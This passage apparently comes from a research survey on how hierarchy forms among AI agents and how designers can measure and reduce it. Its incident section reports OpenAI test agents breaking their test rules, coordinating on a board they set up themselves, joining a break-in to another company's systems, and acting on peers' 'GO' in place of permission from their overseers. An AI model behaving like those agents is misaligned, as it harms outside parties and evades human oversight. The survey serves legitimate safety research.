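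An agent can gain more control by talking when the others readily believe it. Anthropic had models choose routes using reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a model could have identified the liar by comparing them. As the lying became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. A weaker model may therefore give influence to a peer that has neither authority nor reliable information. In Anthropic's test with scattered facts, by contrast, groups gave too little weight to members that had the right information. Making agents more trusting in general would correct this but make them easier to mislead.

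### A coordinator among agents meant to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each intended to work alone. About 1,200 ended up using a message board that one of them had created, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. They broke the rules of their test, and many also took part in breaking into another company's systems. The fullest account of how they came to direct one another is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its researchers and one from the research group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days.

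About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had ranked none of them above the others, but they had different budgets and different tasks, many of which were impossible to complete. Some could run for days, while others were nearly finished when they found the board.

The agent that founded the board had concluded that its task was impossible, and its first message asked for help. It did not set out to lead anyone. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the founder arrived, said it had a large budget left, and asked for the founder's notes, promising to give credit. The founder reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects.

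This successor soon became a coordinator. It noticed that many agents were duplicating one another's work and decided to delegate instead of doing everything itself. In some of its first assignments, it wrote as if to a colleague, suggesting which part of a problem the other agent might take and saying which part it would do itself. It issued 31 assignments by early afternoon on its first day and eventually issued hundreds.

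METR estimates that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% by 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators emerged. Even 5% is a large share for one agent, since an equal split among all 1,200 agents would give each less than 0.1%, but others sent most of the assignments even at its peak.

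These figures understate its influence, because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In one case, it revived a line of experiments that the other agents had mostly dropped. It appointed several agents in turn to own the project and told them to recruit others to run the tests. One of those recruits then received suggestions and code from about a dozen more agents. This resembles the tree form of delegation, although no designer had specified that structure.

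METR traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Even 17% would be considerable for an agent that had no power to pay or dismiss its peers.

AI models did most of the analysis behind these estimates. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the researchers to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify and summarise them. They warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about and may have exaggerated how well coordinated they were. The successor's share of assignments is especially uncertain because it combines counts from two classification methods. METR also had AI models search all the transcripts for team structures, but did not have time to read much of the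 resulting analysis.

### Holds, vetoes and permission

The agents also developed rules that did not depend on any one coordinator. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to pause, VETO or STOP to block an action, and GO to approve one. It could also become the "owner" of a file or project, with the right to decide who could change it. These rules come close to authority in the strict sense, because agents treated them as giving an agent a right that others should respect.

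One team had agreed that only agent B could write to a shared file. The file disappeared, and B did not respond. Another agent, D, had a working copy but hesitated to use it, wondering whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the file missing. D looked for a precedent and found that another agent had once waited before stepping in, so it announced a countdown and restored the file when no one vetoed this. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and said that it was holding writes, which probably means that it left the file alone. The team seems to have respected the role of owner more than the agent that held it.

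An agent with no special position could veto another agent's plan. In one exchange, an agent asked the team whether it could email an outsider, and it dropped the idea after another agent refused on ethical grounds. If any member can block an action, control over that action is shared, even if some members assign most of the work.

But the rules bound only agents that chose to follow them. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead. Another found that somebody had changed its work despite its HOLD. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a team's complaint that one agent's processes were blocking the team's queue and that requests to pause them had been ignored. It also describes agents that read what the group was doing and refused to join.

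A peer's approval could override an agent's own judgment. One agent paused because it doubted that it was allowed to take a certain step. A peer with no right to authorise anything then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on, reasoning that "GO authorization arrived". Another agent treated the absence of a HOLD as permission, though the board had no right to permit or forbid the action.

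Training may explain this readiness to obey. OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents, and believes the unauthorised collaboration began as a generalisation from that training. Anderson points more specifically to training in which a model works as a subagent under an orchestrator, which could teach it to defer to other agents. If so, agents may defer even in a team of equals, and follow the first one to issue orders. METR did not investigate this explanation because the training was outside the scope of its work.

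To obey a particular agent, others must also know who is speaking, and on this board anyone could post under any name. In the simulations by Rachum and colleagues, dominance weakened when agents could not reliably recognise one another, and a coordinator on an unsigned board faces a similar problem. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, a coordinator began signing its messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. METR believes the coordinator mainly wanted to secure its HOLD, GO and VETO messages. At least 19 agents adopted signatures that day and sent 429 signed messages. The protection was incomplete, because at least one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

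### A stable hierarchy or shifting coordination

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes a "sprawling hierarchy" whose founder handed power to a "new boss". For a day or two, part of the group did work much like a hierarchy. The successor inherited the founder's notes, appointed project owners and reached many agents through them. One agent reasoned that it "should obey collective" because the coordinator expected it to.

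The ranking did not last. The successor's share of assignments fell by about three quarters in two days, and when the group took up its largest project, the successor sent some assignments but was not a main coordinator. The successor had hoped the project would help with a goal of its own, and seems to have lost interest when the agents it had assigned found nothing useful. One of the new leaders gained its position by making the project's key technical breakthrough, which others wanted to use, rather than by inheriting authority from the successor. When this agent asked the others to hold off, some reasoned that they should wait for its permission.

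Orders also explain only part of what the agents did. METR had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the largest project during its busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons. Of these agents, 97 hoped to learn how OpenAI would score their work, while only 25 mentioned a direct assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The researchers didn't check these classifications closely, but the gap between the first two figures is large. Most of the agents apparently wanted the same information and could have joined without being told to.

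Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs. This provided a rough test of whether the group could recover. All 11 agents that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the largest project were gone by early that day. Activity fell sharply, but by 13 July a new agent, the one that introduced signatures, was coordinating much of the remaining work.

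The old leaders never returned after this accident, so it is unknown whether the group would have gone back to them. The fall in activity is also hard to interpret, because many ordinary members had stopped too and the project had produced little that the agents could use. Still, the evidence fits shifting coordination better than a stable hierarchy. Throughout the five days, a few agents sent far more assignments than the rest, but which agents did so depended on the project, their remaining budgets and what they had recently discovered.

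Five days may have been too short for a stable ranking to form. Many agents ran for only part of that time, and OpenAI kept launching new ones. Reputations might have had time to develop in a group with steadier membership.

### Agents with little left to lose

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the chances of whichever agent ran them. The successor often told agents with long runs ahead of them to act as recruiters, who found peers with little budget left and persuaded them to take these risks. The founder had handed its work to the successor because the successor had more budget left, so budgets seemed to affect both who led and who took the risks.

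An agent's outside option here was to refuse and continue with its own task. If the task was impossible or the budget nearly spent, that option was worth almost nothing. Bargaining theory predicts that an agent in this position will accept worse terms than one with good prospects.

Two cases suggest that an agent's chance of passing mattered more than its budget alone. One agent still had a very large budget but believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing. It first objected that the experiment would ruin that chance, then reasoned that "Our own utility maybe already near zero", and agreed to end its run. Another agent, which had invented this kind of experiment, was close to finishing and planned to run an ambitious version. But it thought it would probably pass the test, and it estimated that the experiment carried a risk of more than 10%, perhaps more than 20%, for a benefit of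 less than 5%. It cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting its work.

Recruiters used the same logic to persuade other agents. One agent had promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer told it that it had nothing left to lose and that the result could "save hundreds". The agent noted that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but reasoned that going ahead was fairer and better for the group overall. It appears to have kept its promise, though the investigators could not confirm this.

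But the recruiters offered no payment and did not threaten to withhold anything, and METR rarely found explicit trades of any kind. An agent about to finish could also have broken its promise without consequences for itself, because the group would have had no later chance to reward or punish it. Many volunteers said they wanted to help their peers, even when they expected no benefit themselves.

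A team with one shared goal would also give its riskiest jobs to the members whose remaining work is worth the least. Suppose an experiment is worth 5 units to the group but ends the run of the agent that conducts it. If one agent's remaining work is worth 1 unit and another's is worth 8, the group gains 4 by using the first and loses 3 by using the second. An efficient team and a team that exploits its weakest members would therefore choose the same volunteer. Experiments that benefit only the recruiter would distinguish the two teams, because agents with poor prospects would still agree to them if weakness made them compliant, but would refuse if they were acting for the good of the group.

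The incident has no comparison group, so it cannot show why the successor became a coordinator. The successor differed from other early members in its budget, the task it shared with the founder and the notes it inherited, and any of these could have been the reason. OpenAI also withheld the exact budgets, so outsiders cannot test whether they predicted which agents gave assignments and which took the risks. Researchers could run a controlled version by giving copies of one model a harmless shared project, assigning budgets and chances of success at random, and recording which copies became coordinators and which volunteered for work that left them worse off.

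## How hierarchy among agents is detected and measured

METR counted the assignments that agents sent during the OpenAI incident, but this count does not show how much control the senders had. An agent may have the right to overrule its peers and never use it, or it may send orders for work the others would have done anyway. Researchers therefore need separate measures of the authority the system grants each agent, the influence visible in the agents' actions, and the influence an experiment can confirm by changing something and rerunning the system.

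### Authority granted by the system

Permission settings are a poor guide to what an agent can do, because it can often reach the same result in several ways. OpenCode, a program that runs coding agents, has a planning mode in which the main agent may not use the ordinary file editor but can still change the same files by running commands. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures authority by outcomes instead of settings.

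The framework starts with an authority portfolio, a fixed list of 599 outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder or reading a file of credentials. The next step is to find, for each outcome, the minimal groups of participants that can bring it about, meaning groups that would fail if any one member were removed. Each participant, whether a person or an agent, is a "principal", which here means any holder of authority, not the party that delegates a task.

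The framework has three measures:

- System authority is the share of the portfolio that the participants can bring about at all.
- Authority separation is the number of participants in the smallest group for each achievable outcome, averaged over those outcomes.
- Principal authority belongs to one participant. It gets 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if the smallest group it belongs to has two members, 1/3 if that group has three, and 0 if it belongs to none. Its score is the average over the whole portfolio.

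In one mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the assistant asks the user to approve certain actions. Of 599 outcomes, the assistant can bring about 318 alone, 279 with the user's approval, and two not at all. System authority is 597/599, or 0.997. Authority separation is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597, or 1.47. The assistant's score is (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.76, and the user's is 0.23.

In the mode called Full Access, the assistant can bring about all 599 outcomes alone, so all three measures equal 1. This mode adds only two outcomes to what the system can do. Its main effect is to remove the assistant's need for anyone's approval for the other 279.

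Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, has three modes in which the same 552 outcomes are possible, but the user must confirm 473, 382 and 7 of them, respectively. Adding a second model as a reviewer doesn't change which outcomes are possible, but it raises the average number of participants by nearly one and, in the most permissive mode, lowers the assistant's score from 0.92 to 0.47. Gemini's planning mode, unlike OpenCode's, also removes the ability to run commands, leaving only 76 possible outcomes.

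Adding agents does not necessarily add checks. When Codex starts more copies of its assistant, each copy gets the same score as the original because it can do the same things independently. Chen, Jing and colleagues call this replication and distinguish it from separation, in which a new participant's consent becomes necessary.

Agents can also have equal scores when an outcome depends more on one of them than on the others. Suppose again that only agent A can merge changes and that no agent may merge its own. The minimal groups that can get a change into the program are A with B and A with C, so all three agents score 1/2. But only A belongs to both groups. The agents' Shapley values do reflect this difference. A designer using AuthorityLens should therefore note which agents appear in every group. The portfolio should also include ways of blocking others, such as keeping a change out of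 the program, which A can do alone.

The framework measures what participants could do, not how often they do it. A required approval adds a participant even if the approver accepts every request, and Chen, Jing and colleagues note that people accept most permission prompts. If the researchers overlook a way to reach an outcome, they may underestimate what the system can do or overestimate how many participants it needs.

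### Influence visible in behaviour

A researcher can measure influence by turning the system's logs into a network, with an arrow from agent A to agent B for each time A changed what B did. The researcher draws an arrow when B carries out a task that A assigned, adopts A's proposal, or leaves A's override of its decision in place. The researcher also needs to know what B planned beforehand, because otherwise A gets credit for proposing what B was about to do. The authority score in the CAREB-MAS simulation has this weakness.

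Faulkner and colleagues used a looser rule for their elected leaders. They drew an arrow whenever one agent mentioned another by name or nominated it to speak next. These mentions and nominations are easy to extract from a discussion, but they measure attention better than control, because an agent may name another to disagree with it.

Counts and rates of influence can rank agents differently. Suppose B adopts 20 of A's 40 proposals, and A adopts 8 of B's 10. A has changed B's course more often, but B's proposals have a higher success rate (80% against 50%). The count is the better measure of control, and the rates help explain it by showing that A leads because it makes more proposals.

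The next step is to ask how closely the network resembles a ranking. Landau (1951), in *On Dominance Relations and the Structure of Animal Societies*, introduced an index for this, with pecking orders among hens in mind. For each pair of agents, the one that changed the other's course more often counts as the winner. If there are *n* agents and agent *j* wins *vⱼ* of its pairs, the index is

*h* = 12/(*n*³ − *n*) × Σ (*vⱼ* − (*n* − 1)/2)²

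The term (*n* − 1)/2 is the average number of wins, so *h* measures how unequally wins are spread among the agents. It is 0 when all agents have the same number of wins and 1 when they form a perfect ranking.

With four agents, the factor in front is 12/60 = 0.2 and the average is 1.5 wins. If the agents win 3, 2, 1 and 0 pairs, the squared differences are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25. They add up to 5, so *h* = 1. If the agents win 2, 2, 1 and 1, each squared difference is 0.25, the sum is 1, and *h* = 0.2.

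A high hierarchy score means little without a baseline for what chance would produce. Four agents form six pairs, so if a coin toss decided which agent ranked higher in each pair, there would be 2⁶ = 64 equally likely results.

| Wins | Results out of 64 | *h* |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 24 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 24 | 0.2 |

If coin tosses decided every contest among four agents, 24 of the 64 possible outcomes would form a perfect ranking, and the average *h* would be 0.6. Landau showed that the average for *n* equal members is 3/(*n* + 1), which is 0.43 for six agents and 0.27 for ten. According to *socialh*, a paper on software for ranking animals, a value above 0.9 generally indicates a strongly linear hierarchy. Four agents with no real differences would exceed that threshold 37.5% of the time.

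Five agents would form a perfect ranking by chance 12% of the time, and six agents 2% of the time. In a group of fewer than six, even a perfect ranking in a single run is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so small groups need repeated runs. If four agents form a perfect ranking in one run, the same ranking would recur by chance in a second run only 1 time in 64.

The index also ignores margins, so a lead of 11 events to 9 counts as much as a lead of 20 to 0. *Social dominance and cooperation in female vampire bats* addresses this by comparing the real data with 5,000 versions in which each event keeps its two participants but gets a random direction. If the real data are more one-sided than nearly all of the random versions, chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers studying agents should first group events from the same discussion, because ten accepted proposals may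 all follow from one decision.

In large groups, many pairs never interact. Researchers used to record such a pair as a tie and give each side half a win. De Vries (1995) showed in *An improved test of linearity in dominance hierarchies* that this makes the linearity index too low when the relationship is unknown rather than tied. He developed a randomisation test that allows for both unknown and tied pairs.

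### Control through intermediaries

Landau's index counts only direct relationships, but an agent can direct a large group through a few others, as the successor did in July 2026. Mones, Vicsek and Vicsek (2012), in *Hierarchy Measure for Complex Networks*, include this indirect influence. Agent *i*'s local reaching centrality, *C*(*i*), is the share of the other agents that can be reached from it by following arrows through any number of intermediaries. If *C*max is the highest value in a group of *N* agents, the global reaching centrality is

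GRC = Σ (*C*max − *C*(*i*)) / (*N* − 1)

The two indices measure different kinds of hierarchy. The table shows three patterns among four agents. When neither agent in a pair influences the other, each gets half a win.

| Pattern | *h* | GRC |
|---|---|---|
| A directs B, C and D, and there is no other influence | 0.6 | 1 |
| A leads B, C and D, B leads C and D, and C leads D | 1 | 0.67 |
| A leads B, B leads C, C leads D, and D leads A | 0 | 0 |

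Global reaching centrality is therefore better for detecting a single coordinator, and Landau's index for detecting a pecking order.

A few stray events can distort the reaching measure. If A directs the other three agents but each of them has persuaded A once, every agent can reach every other through A, so the index drops from 1 to 0. Researchers can avoid this by drawing one arrow per pair, in the direction of the clear majority of events. Mones and colleagues also define a version that gives stronger links more weight.

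This index also needs a baseline. Mones and colleagues compared real networks with randomly rewired versions in which each member kept the same number of connections. Three peer-to-peer computer networks scored about 0.60, as did their rewired versions, so a score that might look like moderate hierarchy was no higher than the baseline.

### Influence inferred from prediction

Agents can influence one another without any event being logged as a proposal or an order. Transfer entropy is a statistical measure used to look for such influence. The transfer entropy from agent A to agent B is how much information A's past behaviour gives about B's next action, beyond what B's own past gives.

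*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) applies this idea to conversations. A language model estimates the probability of B's next message with and without A's recent posts, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. If the probability is 1/8 with A's posts and 1/32 without them, the posts supply log₂(4) = 2 bits of information. If A's posts regularly help predict B's messages more than B's help predict A's, A may be leading.

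One agent's messages may predict another's without influencing them. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) reports a loose hierarchy among copies of one model, but warns that copies may be easy to predict from one another because they share a model. The agents in that experiment also saw a ranking and one another's scores, which may have helped create the hierarchy. Researchers trying to detect hierarchy should therefore hide such scores from the agents.

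Shared trends can also look like influence. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer entropy on pairs of learning programs from separate runs, which could not have affected each other. All the programs explored less as training went on. The standard test, which compares the data with a randomly shuffled version, detected influence in 100% of the pairs in one game and 99.95% in another.

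Shuffling the data only within short blocks of time preserves the trend, and it reduced these false alarms to 5.25% and 5.50%, about what a 5% test should give. When one of the games had four learners instead of one, the method gave false alarms in 9.8% of pairs. Language-model agents could cause the same problem without any training, for example if they all write fewer new features and more tests as a deadline approaches.

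Other measures describe the group as a whole. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten agents guessed whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know one another's guesses or the size of the group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond in the same way, the total keeps swinging past the target, so some have to adjust differently from others.

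Riedl divided the information that two agents' current guesses give about their next guesses into four parts:

total information = unique to *i* + unique to *j* + redundancy + synergy

Redundancy is information that either agent's guess provides by itself, and synergy is information that only the two guesses together provide. Riedl tested 200 groups in each of three conditions: agents received only the rules, the rules and a personality, or the rules, a personality, and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Riedl found synergy in all three conditions. Agents differed consistently from one another in more groups when they had personalities, and in still more when they were also told to think about the others.

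*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents Riedl's work as a test of whether a team is more than the sum of its parts. In the main experiments, synergy and redundancy together predicted success, but neither did alone. However, the success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and Riedl used only one task.

Synergy has no direction, so it cannot show that one agent controls another. In a game where each agent saw only the group's result, no agent could direct another, but stable differences between agents still appeared. Coordination and distinct roles are therefore not evidence of hierarchy.

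### Influence shown by intervention

The most convincing test of whether one agent controls another is to change what the first does and see whether the second acts differently. The gradient-based measure in the box-pushing simulation estimates this effect using gradients in the agents' networks. With language-model agents, a researcher can instead save the state of a run, change one message, and let the agents continue.

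Suppose A tells B to use a certain database and B does. The researcher reruns B's decision from just before B read the message, 20 times with the original message and 20 times with a neutral one. If B chooses that database 18 times with A's message and 15 times without it, the message raised the probability by only about 15 percentage points. B would probably have chosen the database anyway, and with so few repetitions even this difference could be due to chance.

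Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains that a single rerun isn't enough because a language model may choose differently each time, so an intervention produces a range of outcomes. Restarting from an early step also gives every later decision another chance to change, which can make an irrelevant early message seem important. Researchers should therefore compare reruns that use the altered message to reruns that use the original, not to the recorded run. Shah identifies the deciding step as the last one at which choosing again would still have changed the result.

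Asking a language model to read the transcript and name the decisive step takes less computation than replaying the run, but it is unreliable. On the benchmark that Shah cites, the best such method identified the right step only about 14% of the time. Replays are safe only if the tools are simulated, because rerunning an agent that sends real emails would send them again.

The replay can also show whether B responds to a message's content or to its sender. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replays each decision in a two-player game with several versions of the message. In one version, the partner's words appear to B as B's own message. In another, the partner's message contains only meaningless filler. A researcher could test for status in a larger group by showing B the same proposal under A's name and under C's.

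A test of whether agent A has authority over agent B has to measure B's behaviour rather than the team's success. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called C3, which tries alternative messages from one agent at a fixed point and measures whether the team completes its task. By this measure, an agent whose advice everyone follows would have no effect if the team would have succeeded without that advice.

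Detecting control that builds up over hours takes a larger intervention than changing one message, such as the recovery test of removing A and later bringing it back. In *Social manipulations trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns*, van der Marel, Francis and colleagues (2026) removed captive parakeets of particular ranks and later returned them. Removing A from a team of agents also leaves the team one worker short, so the result should be compared with a run in which another agent leaves for the same length of time. If work slows equally in both cases, A's absence mattered only because the team had fewer members.

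Researchers can test whether a hierarchy comes from turn order by shuffling the order in which agents act and checking whether the first to move becomes the leader. If the same agent leads from every position, the hierarchy has another cause.

### Whether the ranking lasts

A researcher can check whether a ranking persists by comparing the agents' ranks in different parts of the log, but the result can depend on how the log is divided. *Compromise or choose*, a study of wild guineafowl, tested stability by randomly splitting the observations into two halves and correlating the birds' ranks between them, 1,000 times. This shows whether there are enough data for a reliable ranking, but it can miss a change of leader. If A leads all morning and B leads all afternoon, every random half contains some of both periods, so the halves will tend to agree. Splitting the log at noon would reveal the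 change.

As with the authority scores in CAREB-MAS, researchers need to track individuals as well as the group's overall inequality. *The dynamics of dominance*, a review of animal research, points out that hierarchies can return to the same structure even after members change rank.

Riedl's method of shuffling names can be adapted to test whether the same agent leads across rounds. The researcher randomly reassigns the influence scores among the agents within each round, then adds up each agent's total across all rounds. Each shuffle keeps every round as unequal as it was but breaks any link between rounds. If the real leader's total is no higher than the highest total in a typical shuffle, there is little evidence in the log of a lasting leader.

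An agent's control is general if the agents keep their memories between tasks and the same one leads on database work, design and testing, but not if a different specialist leads on each. Restarting the whole system with new random seeds shows whether a particular agent tends to lead. If four agents are equally likely to lead, each should do so about five times in 20 restarts, and the chance that any of them leads 12 or more times is about 0.4%.

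### Competence or position

An agent may lead because it does better work or because of its position in the system. Running the system with different random seeds gives a first indication of which. If the leader changes from run to run, as it did among the identical learners trained by Rachum and colleagues, chance is a more likely explanation than ability. If the same agent leads every time, it may be more able, or it may have started every run in a better position.

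Copies of one model have the same basic ability, so if one copy is more competent, it must have something the others lack, such as better notes, more useful instructions or more experience in its message history. A researcher can test whether control comes from position by moving the merge permission to another agent. The researcher can also swap the agents' notes and, separately, their names. If control moves with the notes, it comes from knowledge, but if it moves with the name alone, the other agents are deferring to a reputation.

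A more direct test varies both the quality of proposals and the name attached to them. Suppose a researcher writes some sound proposals and some flawed ones, then presents each to B under A's name in one replay and C's in another. If B adopts 90% of the sound proposals and 20% of the flawed ones under either name, A probably leads because it makes better proposals. If B adopts 70% of the flawed proposals under A's name but only 20% under C's, B is deferring to A. That may still be reasonable if A has usually been right, but then B should defer less after several of A's proposals fail.

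Animal research gives some reason to doubt that leaders lead because of their own qualities. In *Rapid changes in plasma corticosterone and medial amygdala transcriptome profiles*, researchers regrouped male mice with others that had held the same rank. All 52 new groups formed linear hierarchies within 70 minutes, including those made up entirely of former leaders. *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016) also found that individual differences did not adequately explain hierarchies in hens and cichlid fish. A researcher could repeat the mouse experiment with agents by putting the leaders of several runs, with their memories intact, into one team.

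### A procedure for designers

A designer who wants to know whether a team of peers has a stable hierarchy could combine these methods as follows.

1. List the outcomes that give power over peers, such as merging work, revoking access, spending a shared budget and ending the run. For each, find the minimal groups that can bring it about, and mark any agent that can act alone or that belongs to every group.
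2. Run the team on several tasks, with names, starting order and permissions assigned at random. With four agents, 24 runs per task cover every starting order once. Do not show the agents any influence scores.
3. Log every accepted assignment, adopted proposal and override. To learn what an agent planned before it read a message, save its state and question a copy, so that the question cannot affect the run.
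4. Calculate *h* and global reaching centrality, and compare both with logs in which the direction of each event is random. Then compare the ranking early and late in each run, and across tasks and fresh starts.
5. If one agent seems to lead, replay a random sample of its messages with neutral text and with another agent's name.
6. Remove that agent for a while and return it, and compare the result with the removal of another agent. Then swap its permissions, notes and name with a peer's, one at a time.

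The first step requires no runs and may reveal a problem that the designer can fix immediately. The last two steps require the most resources, so it makes sense to reserve them for teams whose logs show more hierarchy than chance would produce.

Even the full procedure would miss some kinds of control. If B expects A to reject a design and never proposes it, the log contains no message to replay and no decision to override. Replacing A with an agent whose preferences B does not know might reveal this, because B might then propose designs it had held back. An unused veto also leaves no trace in behaviour, though the list of outcomes should include it. Agents may influence one another through channels the designer does not log, such as comments in shared code. An afternoon's test also cannot detect a ranking that takes weeks to form.

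## Ways to reduce hierarchy, and what they cost

A remedy has to match the cause of the hierarchy. If agent B defers to agent A because only A can merge changes, hiding A's name from B changes nothing. If B defers out of habit, giving B permission to merge may not change much. Most remedies also require more model calls, slow the system down or make it less accurate, and some replace one kind of inequality with another.

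### Equalising outside options

Under Nash's bargaining rule, if agent A can earn 4 units without a deal and agent B can earn nothing, A gets 7 of the 10 units they divide. A designer can restore an even split by reserving enough model calls for B to earn 4 units without a deal too. Reserving only enough for B to earn 2 units would make the split 6 to 4.

B must be able to use the reserve while the two agents disagree, because an option available only if B leaves may not affect the deal. A reserve can also be too large. If each agent could earn 6 units alone, no division of 10 units would satisfy both, and they would stop working together. The main drawback is inflexibility, because an agent that runs out of calls cannot use those reserved for another.

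A right to decline protects an agent only if refusing does not reduce its budget or permissions. Some agents in the OpenAI incident agreed to ruin their own runs when they had little left to lose, and a formal right to refuse would have done little to protect them. When agents can refuse without penalty, unpopular work may remain undone. Cursor's equal agents avoided difficult tasks even without this right. A designer could assign declined tasks at random, but then agents could not always refuse.

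Giving every agent the same tools reduces dependence, since one agent no longer needs another to run a test or query a database. It also lets any agent cause the same damage by mistake. The right to change permissions should stay outside the team, because agents in Anthropic's lockout experiment used that right against one another.

The evidence for all three remedies is theoretical. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes a setup in which language models negotiate over a house in six scenarios with different time pressures and outside options. Researchers could adapt this setup to test the remedies.

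### Rotating roles and changing the order

Rotating tasks stops one agent from becoming the only one that can do an important task. Suppose an agent needs ten model calls for its first database task and four for each later one. One specialist completes nine tasks with 42 calls. Three agents that take turns and keep separate notes need 54, because two more agents have to learn the work. The 12 extra calls are needed only once, so they matter much less over 90 tasks than over three.

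Shared records can reduce this drawback and keep the previous specialist from controlling the work through private notes. However, agents need extra calls to write and read the records, and whoever writes them controls what information the others get. Overlapping skills also add overhead, because every agent needs the instructions and context for more than one job. The case for rotation and overlap among language-model agents rests mainly on the theory of task division.

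There is better evidence about the order in which agents act. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, set up debates among two copies of a weak model and one stronger model. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds and then decided by majority vote. The researchers tested ten pairs of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, changing only whether the strong agent spoke before or after the weak ones.

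| | Strong agent last | Strong agent first |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements that the strong agent won | 58.8% | 79.8% |
| Correct final answers | 66.4% | 68.8% |

The first row covers questions that the strong and weak models answered differently when asked alone, and for which the group chose one of those two answers. Speaking first raised a model's influence by 21 percentage points. The effect was larger when the models were closer in ability, which suggests that order could matter even more among copies of one model, though Xu and colleagues did not test such teams.

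They also did not test a random order. If each of their two orders came up half the time, the strong agent would win about 69% of disagreements and the team would answer 67.6% of questions correctly, about 1.2 points lower than if the strong agent always spoke first. A team of equally able copies has no best agent to put first, so it should be able to randomise the order without this loss.

Speaking order matters more in some tasks than in others. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three agents debated politics in all six possible orders. A Republican agent that spoke first moved everyone's early statements to the right, and a Democratic one moved them to the left, but by the closing remarks it no longer mattered whether an opinionated or a neutral agent had begun. When agents scheduled meetings in *CalBench* (2026), speaking order mainly affected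 their privacy. The average cost above the best possible schedule was almost the same for first speakers (1.84) as for later ones (1.86).

Choosing a new random turn order for each job prevents one agent from keeping the first-mover advantage across jobs, but some agent still has it during each job. Reshuffling every round spreads the advantage more evenly, but it makes the work harder to follow and isn't possible when one step depends on the result of another.

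### Hiding identities and collecting answers first

Agents may follow a peer because of who wrote an answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, model an agent's belief as a weight on each possible answer. Reading an answer adds to its weight, by *w*(peer) if a peer wrote it and by *w*(self) if the agent wrote it. When the two disagree,

P(adopts peer's answer) − P(keeps own answer) = [(*b*(peer) − *b*(own)) + (*w*(peer) − *w*(self))] / total weight

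where *b* is the weight that each answer had before. Suppose an agent gives its own answer a weight of 5 and its peer's a weight of 3. If reading the peer's answer adds 4 and rereading its own adds 1, the totals are 7 and 6, so it switches 54% of the time despite having believed its own answer more. If both add 2.5, it switches 42% of the time.

Choi and colleagues made the two additions equal by removing the labels that marked which answer was an agent's own and which was a peer's. They tested teams of five copies of one model, and each agent saw one other agent's answer. The table shows what agents did after a disagreement over a medical question. The percentages can add up to less than 100 because an agent could also choose a third answer.

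| Model | With labels: adopted peer's / kept own | Without labels: adopted peer's / kept own |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80% / 19% | 51% / 49% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 62% / 38% | 51% / 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% / 39% | 39% / 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% / 49% | 41% / 48% |

Across five models and four sets of questions, labels made agents favour their peers in 18 of 20 cases. When the labels were removed, the two larger models favoured their own and their peers' answers almost equally. Llama switched from favouring its peer's answers to favouring its own by about as much, and Mistral hardly changed.

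Hiding the labels also reduced useful persuasion. With Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, agents abandoned a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but they also corrected their own mistakes 14.9% less often. That is worthwhile when all the agents are equally reliable. If some agents were more reliable than others, hiding the labels would also remove a reason to listen to a real expert.

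This experiment hid whether an answer came from a peer, but not which peer it came from, so it doesn't show that anonymity would end deference to a particular leader. The learning agents that Rachum and colleagues studied formed weaker rankings when they could not reliably recognise one another, but those agents were much simpler than language models.

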